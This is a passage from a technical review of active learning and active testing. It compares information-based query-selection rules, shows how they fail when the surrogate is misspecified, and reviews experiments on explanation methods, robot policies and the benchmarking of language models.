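Averaging the information over the target values matters because the information about all of them jointly is often the same as the ordinary information gain. If z is itself one of the targets, then knowing the function at every target includes knowing f(z), and only the noise in the answer remains uncertain. The joint information is then ½ ln(1 + v(z)/σ²), which is the ordinary information gain. Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, point out that with constant noise the joint rule therefore picks the candidate with the highest variance whenever every candidate is also a target. It behaves differently only when some candidates lie outside the target region.

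### Cohn's rule

In *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan (1996) choose the query they expect to leave the lowest average variance over a set of reference inputs, drawn from the distribution of inputs that matter. This criterion is also called integrated posterior variance, or expected variance reduction when the aim is stated as maximising the drop in variance.

Cohn had already worked out the fall for a neural network that is approximately linear in its parameters. For the linear surrogate it follows from the update that greedy selection already uses, which lowers V by Vzzᵀ​V/(1 + zᵀVz), so the model variance at r falls by

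σ²(rᵀVz)² / (1 + zᵀVz) = c² / (v(z) + σ²).

A query therefore scores well if its answer is strongly related to many of the targets. High variance at z raises the score only to the extent that z shares that variance with the targets.

Cohn and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated arm with two joints, predicting the position of the tip from the joint angles. In each round they drew 64 reference inputs and 64 candidates. With a mixture of 60 Gaussians as the surrogate, the rule's mean squared error was consistently a third of that from random queries. The rule also did much better than random queries with a second surrogate, which fits a separate weighted line around each prediction. With 100 past queries, choosing the next one with this surrogate took about 0.3 seconds on a workstation of the time.

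### Information about the unqueried inputs

Krause and colleagues looked at where a variance rule places temperature sensors. The most uncertain positions tend to be far apart, so many sensors end up along the walls, and a sensor on a wall wastes the part of its range that falls outside the room. They used instead a criterion that Caselton and Zidek proposed in 1984, the information that the measured positions give about all the unmeasured ones. The greedy version adds the candidate for which

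½ ln( variance given the queried inputs / variance given the other unqueried inputs )

is largest. The numerator favours candidates that past queries say little about, and the denominator favours candidates in the middle of the remaining ones, whose values the neighbours would pin down. On temperature data from an office and rainfall data from the Pacific Northwest, this criterion gave more accurate predictions with fewer sensors than the entropy rule or several classical designs.

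The criterion doesn't count what a query reveals about its own input. This is a flaw if an isolated input matters, because only a query there can settle its output. Krause and colleagues report that Caselton and other colleagues later argued against the criterion for cases where the measured positions account for much of the total uncertainty. The score also falls back to zero if the investigator queries the whole pool.

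### Expected predictive information gain

Bickford Smith and colleagues proposed expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. It is the information that the answer at z gives about the answer at a random target input:

EPIG(z) = E_r( H[y_r] − E_y( H[y_r | z, y] ) ).

The investigator chooses the distribution of r. MacKay's average measures information about the function's value at each target, whereas EPIG measures information about a future answer there, including its noise, so targets whose answers are hard to predict anyway count for less. For a classifier, maximising EPIG is the same as minimising the expected cross-entropy of its predictions after the query, if the surrogate's own probabilities are right.

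When predictions are Gaussian, each rule averages a simple score over the targets. For a linear surrogate with 20 weights and 100 targets, computing the ordinary information gain takes about 400 multiplications per candidate.

| Rule | Score of candidate z for target r | Multiplications per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected variance reduction | c² / (v(z) + σ²) | 800 |
| Mean marginal information gain | −½ ln(1 − c² / (v(r)(v(z) + σ²))) | 2,400 |
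| EPIG | −½ ln(1 − c² / ((v(r) + σ²)(v(z) + σ²))) | 2,400 |

Expected variance reduction takes less computation because the investigator can average over the targets in advance. If R is the average of rrᵀ, the average of (rᵀVz)² is zᵀ(VRV)z, so the investigator has to compute the matrix VRV only once per round.

A small example shows how the rules differ. Suppose the pool has four inputs. Three lie in a row, half a length scale apart, and the fourth is far away. The surrogate is a Gaussian process with prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.25. No inputs have been queried yet, and all four are targets.

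| Rule | End of the row | Middle of the row | Isolated input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain (nats) | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| Expected variance reduction | 0.429 | 0.512 | 0.200 |
| Mean marginal information gain (nats) | 0.367 | 0.445 | 0.201 |
| EPIG (nats) | 0.248 | 0.300 | 0.128 |
| Information about the other three inputs (nats) | 0.655 | 0.747 | 0 |

Information gain is the same for all four inputs, and the four other rules all choose the middle of the row. *Bayesian Transfer Operators in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) uses the criterion in the table's last row to choose a small set of points to represent a large dataset, rather than to choose queries, and gives as its reason that the criterion ranks isolated points lower.

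For class labels, EPIG takes more computation than BALD because it needs the joint distribution of the candidate's label and the target's label. With 1,000 candidates, 100 targets, 100 parameter draws and ten classes, BALD takes about a million steps and EPIG about a billion. But EPIG's steps are only arithmetic on stored predictions. It doesn't need to refit the surrogate for each possible answer, which made some older prediction-based rules very slow.

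### Does aiming at predictions help?

In the experiment with 100,000 candidates, EPIG performed well on the pool where BALD failed. Bickford Smith and colleagues also compared the two rules on telescope, satellite and speech data, using random forests and neural networks with 300 labels. EPIG was clearly better in some cases and matched BALD in the rest. On the MNIST digits, it beat both BALD and random choice in three settings. Its lead was largest when the task was only to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits, with the others labelled "neither", because BALD wasted labels on the irrelevant digits. EPIG kept nearly all of its advantage when the target inputs came from the pool, so an investigator with no better idea of which inputs matter can draw target inputs from there.

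Hübotter and colleagues tested the joint-information rule and the total-variance rule on simulated Gaussian processes where only part of the input space, the target region, mattered. Both beat the variance rule, whether or not it was confined to that region. When the function is smooth, its values just outside the region help predict those inside, so confining the queries loses information. With a rough function, the outside inputs added nothing, and the joint-information rule did not select them. The advantage over the unconfined variance rule grew as the target region shrank.

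Hübotter and colleagues also studied targets that the investigator cannot query. If a laboratory can set its table to only one height, half a length scale from the height of interest, the model variance at the height of interest cannot fall below 1 − 0.88², or about 0.22, however many trials the laboratory runs. They prove that under both rules the variance at each target converges to the lowest value that the permitted queries allow. The proof assumes that the gains are submodular, which may not hold when the targets exclude some of the candidates.

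The earlier results for HIPE, from 2025, also favour aiming at predictions over aiming at the hyperparameters alone.

### When the surrogate has the wrong form

All the rules above assume that the surrogate has the right form, an assumption that worried MacKay. When the form is wrong, the rules can fail badly, even on a very simple black box.

Suppose the black box returns x² for inputs x between −1 and 1, and the surrogate is a straight line, with z = (1, x) and V = I at the start. As in the earlier straight-line example, the queries alternate between the two ends, so every answer is 1. After t queries, half at each end, the surrogate predicts t/(t + 1) for every x, and V is I/(t + 1).

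| Queries | Fitted constant | Mean squared error over the interval | Average model variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.33σ² |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.20 | 0.44σ² |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.42 | 0.12σ² |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.52 | 0.013σ² |

The fit tends to the constant 1, whose mean squared error is the average of (1 − x²)², or 8/15 ≈ 0.533. The surrogate is worse after 100 queries than it was before the first, even though its model variance has fallen a hundredfold. Uniform random queries would lead to the best straight line, the constant 1/3, with an error of 4/45 ≈ 0.089.

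Learning the noise variance makes the problem worse. The line passes almost exactly through every answer, so with a vague conjugate prior the estimate of σ² after 100 queries is 1/101. The surrogate's estimate of its typical prediction error is then about 0.1, but the actual typical error is 0.72.

Choosing queries to improve predictions instead of parameter estimates does not help here. With targets spread evenly over the interval, expected variance reduction puts its first query in the centre and the rest at the ends, and the fit again tends to 1. EPIG is nearly proportional to expected variance reduction once the model variance is small, so it also queries the ends. Both rules choose the inputs that would best predict the others if the function were a straight line, without using the black box's answers.

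Cohn and colleagues split the expected squared error into noise, variance and squared bias (the error that remains when the surrogate's average prediction is wrong). Their rule minimises only the variance. They assume the bias is negligible and warn of significant errors when it is not. In the example, the variance goes to zero and the squared bias goes to 0.533.

### Replies to the misspecification problem

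The most direct reply is to use a richer surrogate, but this only moves the problem to functions that the new surrogate can't represent. If the features are 1, x and x², the most informative design puts a third of the queries at each end and a third in the centre, and the surrogate recovers x² exactly. If the black box is x⁴, the same queries return 1, 0 and 1, so the surrogate learns x², with a mean squared error of 0.025, against 0.006 for the best quadratic. A Gaussian process spreads its queries out and can follow almost any smooth curve, though it can still learn a bad length scale.

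A richer surrogate doesn't help when the straight line is itself the explanation, as in LIME. No line is exactly right, and the best one depends on which inputs count. The best constant is 1/3 over the whole interval but 1 over the two ends. To find the line that best summarises the black box over a neighbourhood, an investigator has to sample that neighbourhood. EAGLE may have a mild form of the same problem, because its score peaks at one distance from the input being explained.

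A few held-out queries can check the surrogate's predictions. Suppose the investigator makes ten extra queries on random inputs and does not use them to fit the line. The line's average squared error on these queries will be about 0.5, give or take 0.1, while the surrogate's predictive variance is 0.01. The inputs must be random, because further queries at the ends would show almost no error.

Mixing random queries into the selected ones only partly reduces the error. If a share ε of the queries is uniform and the rest go to the ends, the fitted constant tends to 1 − 2ε/3, and the error tends to 0.089 + 0.444(1 − ε)². Making a fifth of the queries random lowers the error only from 0.533 to 0.373, and making half of them random lowers it to 0.200. The random queries help more if the investigator also uses them to detect the misfit and change the surrogate.

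An investigator can use MacKay's third criterion to find the misfit deliberately. After several queries at the ends, a straight line predicts a value near 1 in the centre, while a quadratic surrogate remains very uncertain there. One query in the centre returns 0, which leaves little doubt that the quadratic fits better. This works only if the investigator has thought of a second model that is at least roughly right.

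All these precautions are less efficient if the line is right. Earlier, for instance, evenly spread queries needed twice as many trials. In this example, doubling the trials is a small drawback compared with an error six times too large.

### Estimating an average

Sometimes the investigator wants a single number, such as a robot policy's average score over all 2,331 configurations, rather than the parameters or a map. Averaging the answers at the most uncertain inputs gives a biased estimate, because those inputs are not typical of the pool. In the x² example, the queries are all at the ends of the interval, so every answer is 1, but the true average is 1/3. More queries there do not help, and averaging the surrogate's predictions over the interval also gives nearly 1.

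Reweighting can correct for an uneven choice of inputs, but only if every input had some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the top-ranked candidate gives the other inputs no chance, and no weight can restore them. Active testing therefore draws each input at random with probabilities that the investigator chooses, and counts unlikely draws more heavily. The standard estimator, which Farquhar and colleagues introduced in 2021 under the name LURE, multiplies the m-th of M answers from a pool of N by

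1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1 ),

where q is the probability of that draw from the inputs that remained. If all remaining inputs are equally likely, the weight is 1 and the estimate is the ordinary average. With a single query it is 1/(Nq).

Suppose the model under test has losses of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 on the four inputs in the pool. The true average loss is 0.4, and the investigator can make only one query.

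| Probabilities of choosing each input | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first, with no weighting | 0.8 | 0 |
| Equal | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| In proportion to the losses: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| A bad guess: 1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

Drawing in proportion to the losses is ideal, and here one query gives the exact average. But the investigator does not know the losses and has to predict them with a surrogate. The risk is a noisier estimate. In the last row, the estimate is still right on average, but its standard deviation is twice that of plain random sampling.

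Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, reduce the variance further with a proxy, a cheap predictor that guesses the label of every input in the pool. They replace each loss by

loss − λ × (proxy loss − average proxy loss).

The subtracted terms average to zero over the pool, so the average loss does not change, but if the proxy is good, the corrected losses vary much less. In the example, with proxy losses of 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 and λ = 1, the four losses become 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, and their standard deviation with equal probabilities falls from 0.24 to 0.07. The best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the original estimate and the correction, so a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance. If the estimate and the correction vary on a similar scale, λ = 1 reduces the variance when ρ is above ½, and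 the more cautious λ = ½ does so when ρ is above ¼.

The sampling probabilities also have to change, since an input with a large loss is no longer very useful to query if the proxy predicts that loss well. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues draw inputs roughly in proportion to the size of the adjusted loss that the surrogate predicts, and mix in a small share of uniform draws to keep every probability above zero.

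They tested this on four tabular and two image datasets, with 500 labels and 1,000 runs each. Their estimates had lower median squared error than random sampling, LURE and an estimate from the surrogate alone, with a few exceptions. The surrogate-only estimate was sometimes better at very small budgets, and λ = 1 did no better than random sampling on one of the image datasets. Their 90% confidence intervals were also narrower than the other methods' intervals and needed no more labels to reach the right coverage.

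Plain random sampling beat LURE on both image datasets, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly, as in the last row of the table. The proxy made the new method less sensitive to these errors, because they affected only the smaller, adjusted losses.

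## How have these rules done on real black-box models?

The formulas for information gain hold only if the surrogate has the right form, and no simple surrogate exactly matches a random forest, a robot policy or a language model. So we need experiments to find out whether the rules save queries in practice. Most experiments compare the rules' queries with random ones, and few compare them with queries spread evenly over the inputs, which can be harder to beat.

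### EAGLE

Chugh and colleagues tested EAGLE on six datasets. Four are tables of records: COMPAS, German Credit (credit risk), Adult Income (US census records) and Magic (simulated telescope signals). For each, the black box was a random forest of 100 trees with an accuracy between 71.5% and 86.8%. The other two are the image sets MNIST and ImageNet, with neural networks as the black boxes. For images, the surrogate had one weight per patch, with 20 patches for an MNIST digit and 50 for an ImageNet photograph.

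They explained the black box's output on 50 inputs per dataset, using the query loop described earlier with 500 queries per explanation. BayesLIME fits the same surrogate but ranks candidates by predictive variance without weighting them by distance, so this comparison isolates the effect of the selection rule.

They measured progress by D-efficiency, which is (det V₀ / det V_t)^(1/d), where V₀ is the matrix V before any query. The total information gain equals (d/2) ln(D-efficiency). The table shows how many queries EAGLE needed to reach the D-efficiency that BayesLIME reached with 500, and how long each method took for 500 queries.

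| Dataset | Queries EAGLE needed | Saving | EAGLE's time (s) | BayesLIME's time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 390 | 22% | 8.16 | 14.56 |
| German Credit | 340 | 32% | 15.61 | 23.63 |
| Adult Income | 310 | 38% | 10.46 | 17.27 |
| Magic | 310 | 38% | 26.72 | 31.29 |
| MNIST | 380 | 24% | 0.69 | 3.36 |
| ImageNet | 390 | 22% | 7.08 | 34.73 |

Plain LIME took 0.11 seconds for 500 queries on COMPAS.

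Chugh and colleagues also measured stability by explaining the same input several times and comparing the five most important features from each pair of runs. The score is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two identical lists score 1, and two lists that share four of their five features score 4/6, or 0.67.

| Method | COMPAS | German Credit | Adult Income | Magic | MNIST | ImageNet |
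|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.772 | 0.645 | 0.669 | 0.647 | 0.733 | 0.704 |
| BayesLIME | 0.770 | 0.631 | 0.674 | 0.617 | 0.765 | 0.755 |
| GLIME | 0.635 | 0.546 | 0.559 | 0.624 | 0.519 | 0.920 |
| Tilia | 0.834 | 0.721 | 0.783 | 0.647 | 0.733 | 0.734 |
| EAGLE | 0.802 | 0.775 | 0.822 | 0.785 | 0.861 | 0.825 |

EAGLE scored highest on four datasets. Tilia, which fits a small decision tree instead of a straight line, scored highest on COMPAS. GLIME, which draws its altered inputs from a distribution concentrated near the input being explained, scored highest on ImageNet by a wide margin but did poorly on MNIST.

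### What EAGLE's scores measure

D-efficiency depends on which inputs the investigator queries and on their distance weights, but not on the black box's answers. The savings in the first table would therefore be the same if the black box returned random numbers. EAGLE's rule tries to maximise D-efficiency, so the savings confirm that the rule works as designed, but they don't show that the explanations are better.

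Chugh and colleagues report that D-efficiency rises with the prior precision λ, where the starting V is V₀ = I/λ. By their definition it should fall, because it equals det(I + S/λ)^(1/d), where S is the sum of π(z)zzᵀ over the queries. They may have used the same V₀ for every prior. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison with BayesLIME at a single prior, but it makes the scores at different priors hard to interpret.

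Stability doesn't measure accuracy either. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to x², the rule queries the two ends in every run, so it gives the same wrong line every time. EAGLE may gain some of its stability in a similar way, because it queries the top-scoring inputs from a large pool, and these are similar in each run.

A second stability result supports this suspicion. Chugh and colleagues used a single score to measure how consistent the weights' signs and ranking were. On COMPAS, EAGLE typically needed 70 queries to match the consistency BayesLIME reached with 500, but 390 to match its D-efficiency. EAGLE therefore had less information about the weights at 70 queries than BayesLIME had at 500, so information alone probably doesn't explain the consistency.

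A more direct test would compare the black box's outputs with the surrogate's predictions on random inputs near the one being explained. Neither D-efficiency nor the stability scores make this comparison.

EAGLE's top-10 selection could also be improved, since it ignores overlap within a batch. Increasing the pool size from 100 to 2,000 made little difference.

### How many queries are enough?

Chugh and colleagues also give a bound on the number of queries needed. With probability 1 − δ, the estimated weights are within a distance ν of the true weights φ* once

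t ≥ (1/κ) × ( (β + |φ*|)²/ν² − 1 ),  with β = σ√(d + 2√(d ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The error in the weights comes partly from noise and partly from the prior, which pulls the estimates towards zero. β bounds the error from noise, and the length |φ*| bounds the error from the prior. Both errors shrink as the queries accumulate, at a rate that depends on κ. The smallest eigenvalue of S is at least κt, which means that the queries keep adding information about every direction of the weights.

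The bound depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the black box is linear, apart from Gaussian noise. A random forest isn't linear, so it has no true weights for the estimates to approach. The second is that κ is above zero. EAGLE's rule tends to query uncertain directions, but Chugh and colleagues assume this condition rather than derive it from the rule.

They conclude that the number of queries grows linearly with the number of weights d. This is true only if κ stays fixed as d grows, which their other assumptions rule out. Each query has length at most 1 and weight at most 1, so the eigenvalues of S sum to at most t, and the smallest is at most t/d. So κ is at most 1/d, and the bound grows at least as fast as d².

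For example, suppose σ = 0.1, |φ*| = 0.5, ν = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With 20 weights, β is 0.64, and even with the largest possible κ the bound is about 2,600 queries, five times the budget in the experiments. With 40 weights it is about 7,000.

### Mapping a robot policy

The robot study has better evidence about accuracy because Liao and colleagues could check the surrogate against results for every configuration. They fine-tuned an off-the-shelf policy, π₀, on 120 to 160 demonstrations per task, then ran all 2,331 configurations on a real arm, 804 for each of two tasks and 723 for the third.

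The comparison of selection rules replayed these results. When a rule picked a configuration, the program looked up its recorded score, so each experiment could be repeated with different random starts without running the robot again. Each run had a budget of 100 trials, the first 30 of them random.

They measured the root mean square error of the surrogate's predictions and the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood is higher when the surrogate's predicted distributions give high probability to the actual scores, so it also rewards accurate estimates of uncertainty.

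Active testing typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than random testing to reach random testing's best error, and 50 to 65 fewer to reach its best log-likelihood. Active testing's results also varied less between runs, which matters to an evaluator who will run the procedure only once. But random testing was a strong baseline, and some active variants did worse.

The log-likelihood result probably overstates the benefit of choosing queries. Active testing matched random testing's best value 65 trials early, after 35 trials, but the rule chose only five of those 35. Five well-chosen trials are unlikely to raise the log-likelihood as much as 70 random ones. The gap more likely comes from the surrogates, since Liao and colleagues always used a Gaussian process for random testing but used neural networks for some active variants. Only the active variants with the same Gaussian process isolate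 the effect of the selection rule.

They also tested whether the finished map could guide further training. One strategy collected new demonstrations at configurations that had failed during testing. The other collected them at configurations where the surrogate confidently predicted failure, including untested ones. Using observed failures improved scores more. On the cup task, where the top score is 3, the average score rose by 0.61 with observed failures and by 0.45 with predicted ones. On the pot task, the rise with predicted failures was between a fifth and about half as large as with observed ones, depending on the camera position and table height.

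### Why BALD and the standard deviation disagreed

Liao and colleagues compared four selection rules: BALD, the posterior standard deviation, integrated variance and EPIG. On a Gaussian process, BALD gave a better log-likelihood than the standard deviation or integrated variance, with a similar error. They drew no separate conclusion about EPIG. They judged BALD with an ensemble of four neural networks to be the best combination overall.

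The difference between BALD and the standard deviation is surprising because the two rules agree on an ordinary Gaussian process. Riis and colleagues note that the two no longer agree on a fully Bayesian Gaussian process, which averages over many hyperparameter settings.

The explanation is probably in the software. Liao and colleagues say BALD measures information about "the model parameters" but don't specify which ones. They used BoTorch for their Gaussian processes and list two versions, an ordinary one and a fully Bayesian one with 128 draws of the hyperparameters. BoTorch's BALD function, which targets the hyperparameters, stops with an error unless it is given the fully Bayesian version. If they used this function, their BALD and their standard deviation had different targets, and the equivalence does not apply.

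BALD's better log-likelihood has two possible explanations. Its queries may have identified the hyperparameters better, which would make the uncertainty estimates more accurate. Or the fully Bayesian surrogate may have given better uncertainty estimates regardless of the queries, because it accounts for uncertainty about the hyperparameters. Running all four rules on the same fully Bayesian Gaussian process would show whether BALD's queries contributed to the improvement.

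BALD's prediction error was competitive in the robot study, unlike in the tests by Hvarfner and colleagues and by Riis and colleagues. The robot study's 30 random trials may have helped, because they covered the space before BALD began, whereas Riis and colleagues started with only three queries.

### Testing language models

Benchmarks for language models are a natural use for these rules, since each question is a query and the answer is a pass or a fail. The usual surrogate is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a pass is

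p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β))),

where θ is the ability of the model under test and β is the difficulty of the question. The difficulties come from earlier results with other models, so only θ is unknown.

The standard rule chooses the question with the largest Fisher information about θ, which here is p(1 − p). When the current variance v of θ is small, the expected information gain is approximately ½ p(1 − p)v, so both rules choose the question whose outcome is closest to even odds, which also has the largest predictive variance. The earlier warning about coin-toss trials doesn't apply, because in the Rasch model the outcome of every question depends on ability in the same way.

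In versions with several abilities, each question has a vector α describing how strongly it depends on each ability. The score becomes p(1 − p)αᵀVα, where V is the current covariance of the abilities. This has the same form as EAGLE's π(z)zᵀVz, with p(1 − p) in place of the distance weight π(z).

With this surrogate, unlike the linear one, the best next query depends on the earlier answers. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows how much by simulating a model that improves during training. On HellaSwag, a set of sentence-completion questions, the most informative questions were very easy at the start of training and very difficult at the end, so no fixed set of questions would have been best throughout.

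*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tested these rules on a working product, a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers rerun a benchmark of 519 questions whenever they change it, and each run takes about three hours. The paper used 287 past runs to estimate the questions' difficulties and 287 later runs to test the rules. The table gives the average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points.

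| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Fixed set, spread evenly over difficulty | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 | 1.03 |

The one-ability rule was no better than random choice at 100 questions, although it did well with more. The several-ability rule was clearly the best. Its error with 200 questions was about what random choice would reach with 340. This estimate assumes that the error of random sampling falls in the usual way as questions are added, which roughly fits the reported figures. She and Lin think the several-ability rule does better because it can select questions on abilities that earlier questions did not cover.

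They deployed the fixed set anyway because it was simpler to operate. It also worked on five other families of agents without new calibration.

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) had the harder goal of predicting scores on tasks where the language model had answered no questions. They collected the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Their rule minimises the average prediction variance over the target questions, so it is a form of Cohn's rule. In preliminary tests it did better than other design criteria.

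After 16 questions, the average error on 112 unseen tasks was below 7 percentage points. It was still just below 6 after 128 questions, so most of the remaining error probably comes from differences between tasks that more questions about other tasks can't remove. The rule consistently beat random choice, while the other methods did about as well as random choice from roughly 64 questions on. Choosing questions one at a time also beat choosing the whole set in advance, except with the largest numbers of questions.

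Other results are less favourable. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) tried to recover the ranking of language models on a full benchmark from a subset of its questions. One rule computed Fisher information at the best estimate of ability, and another averaged it over the uncertainty in that estimate. Neither reliably beat random choice at any subset size. But rankings based on abilities re-estimated from random subsets already had a correlation of about 0.86 to 0.99 with the full ranking, so there was little room for improvement.

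An adaptive subset also makes the raw score misleading. She and Lin's rules pick questions that the agent has roughly even odds of getting right, so even a strong agent would fail about half of them. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) warns that such subsets may not represent the full benchmark, and that reliable scores need a correction and, for some methods, good historical data. She and Lin used the fitted model to predict the answers to the questions they skipped.

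### Estimating a language model's average loss

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, instead used the reweighting estimator LURE, which corrects for uneven selection without relying on the surrogate's predictions. Their black boxes were the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. The surrogate was also a language model, which they gave a few labelled examples in its prompt and never updated.

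In one study, researchers drew each input with a probability proportional to the loss that the surrogate expected there. The resulting estimates had a median squared error 32% lower than with random inputs. Since the squared error of random sampling is roughly proportional to one over the number of labels, random sampling would need about 1.5 times as many labels to match this. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate was also good enough to test a model ten times its size.

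In one case the method did badly, which Berrada and colleagues traced to many wrong labels in the dataset. LURE's weights may explain why. An input that looks easy has a low chance of selection, so LURE gives it a large weight if it is selected. If its label is wrong, the estimator multiplies that weight by a large loss.

An investigator who runs the procedure only once can't compare repeated runs to detect this failure, so Berrada and colleagues estimate the error from a single run by resampling its weighted losses. Their approximate 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time.

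### Evenly spread queries

The robot study mainly compares active testing with random queries, which leave gaps. If an evaluator divided the 804 configurations of one robot task into 100 groups of about eight similar ones, 100 random trials would miss about a third of the groups, whereas an evenly spread plan would put one trial in each. Part of active testing's advantage may come from avoiding these gaps, which doesn't require a surrogate.

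In *Surrogate modeling for probability distribution estimation*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared an evenly spread design with three active rules on 16 engineering problems, running 1,920 analyses in total. The black boxes were formulas and structural simulators, and the goal was to estimate the whole distribution of the output, including rare values. The evenly spread design placed each new query as far as possible from the earlier ones. One of the active rules queried wherever the predictive variance was largest.

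The active rules gave no systematic improvement. The variance rule was the least efficient of the four methods overall. The table compares the evenly spread design with whichever active rule did best on each problem, which favours the active rules.

| Surrogate | Problems where an active rule was more efficient | Largest saving | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 10 of 16 | 67% | None |
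| Polynomial | 7 of 16 | 30% | 43% |
| Polynomial plus Gaussian process | 7 of 16 | 22% | 33% |

Su and colleagues attribute the weak results to the shape of the functions. Active rules help when a function is much more irregular in some regions than in others, and on all 16 problems the irregularity was fairly even. By contrast, the rocket simulator that Gramacy and Lee studied has a sharp ridge near the speed of sound.

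With a Gaussian process, the variance rule would not send extra queries to such a ridge anyway. In effect, it is another way of spreading queries out. It can improve on an even spread mainly by learning that some inputs matter more than others and adjusting the spacing to match.

Su and colleagues also found that the choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice of queries. The robot study is consistent with this, since its best results came from an ensemble rather than a Gaussian process. She and Lin's fixed sets also spread questions evenly, in their case over difficulty. They beat the one-ability adaptive rule at 100 questions, but the several-ability rule beat them at both sizes. So an information rule can do better than an even spread, but only with a surrogate that represents the differences between queries well.

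### Selection time and the price of a query

Choosing queries pays only if the queries it saves would have taken longer than the choosing.

EAGLE on COMPAS fails this test. It needs about 6.3 seconds to make 390 queries, judging by its times at 200 and 500. Random querying needs roughly 500 queries to reach the same D-efficiency, judging by BayLIME, which does not choose its queries adaptively and was about as far behind EAGLE as BayesLIME was. EAGLE therefore saves time only if the 110 queries it avoids would take more than about 0.06 seconds each, but the random forest takes about 0.0002 seconds per query.

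EAGLE took about 70 times as long as plain LIME. Chugh and colleagues call the increase in computation modest, which is true compared with BayesLIME. But in the 8.16 seconds EAGLE took for 500 queries, LIME could have made about 40,000. Eighty times as many random queries would make the standard errors about nine times smaller, a far greater reduction than a better choice of 500 queries could achieve.

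The calculation is very different for a slow black box, such as a hosted model that takes a second per query, where saving 110 queries saves nearly two minutes. EAGLE's arithmetic should take well under a second in total, so most of the 8 seconds is probably overhead, such as generating 49 pools of 1,000 altered inputs.

For the robot, saving 20 to 40 trials saves the operator 20 to 40 minutes per task. Even if refitting the surrogate and scoring the pool took five seconds per round, the 30 to 50 rounds needed would take only about three or four minutes. Riis and colleagues similarly argue that fully Bayesian Gaussian processes are worth the slow fitting, because a single run of an engineering simulator can take minutes or hours.

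The benefit is less clear for the data-analysis agent. A three-hour run of 519 questions averages 21 seconds per question, so skipping 140 questions would save about 50 minutes. But the adaptive rule needs each answer before it can choose the next question. If the full run handles ten questions at once, each question takes about three and a half minutes, and running 200 in sequence would take more than 11 hours. A fixed set avoids this problem, and so would adaptive batches.

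Queries can also differ in how many tokens (the units of text that language models process) they use. Krumdick and colleagues found that an average question about tables with errors took 60 times as many tokens as one about world religions. Dividing each question's score by its expected number of tokens cut the total tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the questions with the fewest expected tokens, regardless of information, did not work.

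The surrogate may need a lot of compute. Berrada and colleagues had to run theirs on every input in the pool. The extra compute matters little when people must label the answers by hand, but it matters when the labels already exist and the aim is to run the tested model less often. Suppose the compute for a run is proportional to the number of parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter surrogate helps to test a 70-billion-parameter model. If 400 chosen inputs are as informative as 590 random ones, they save 190 runs of the larger model. Running the surrogate on a pool of 1,900 inputs uses as much compute as those 190 runs, so with a larger pool random testing uses less compute overall.
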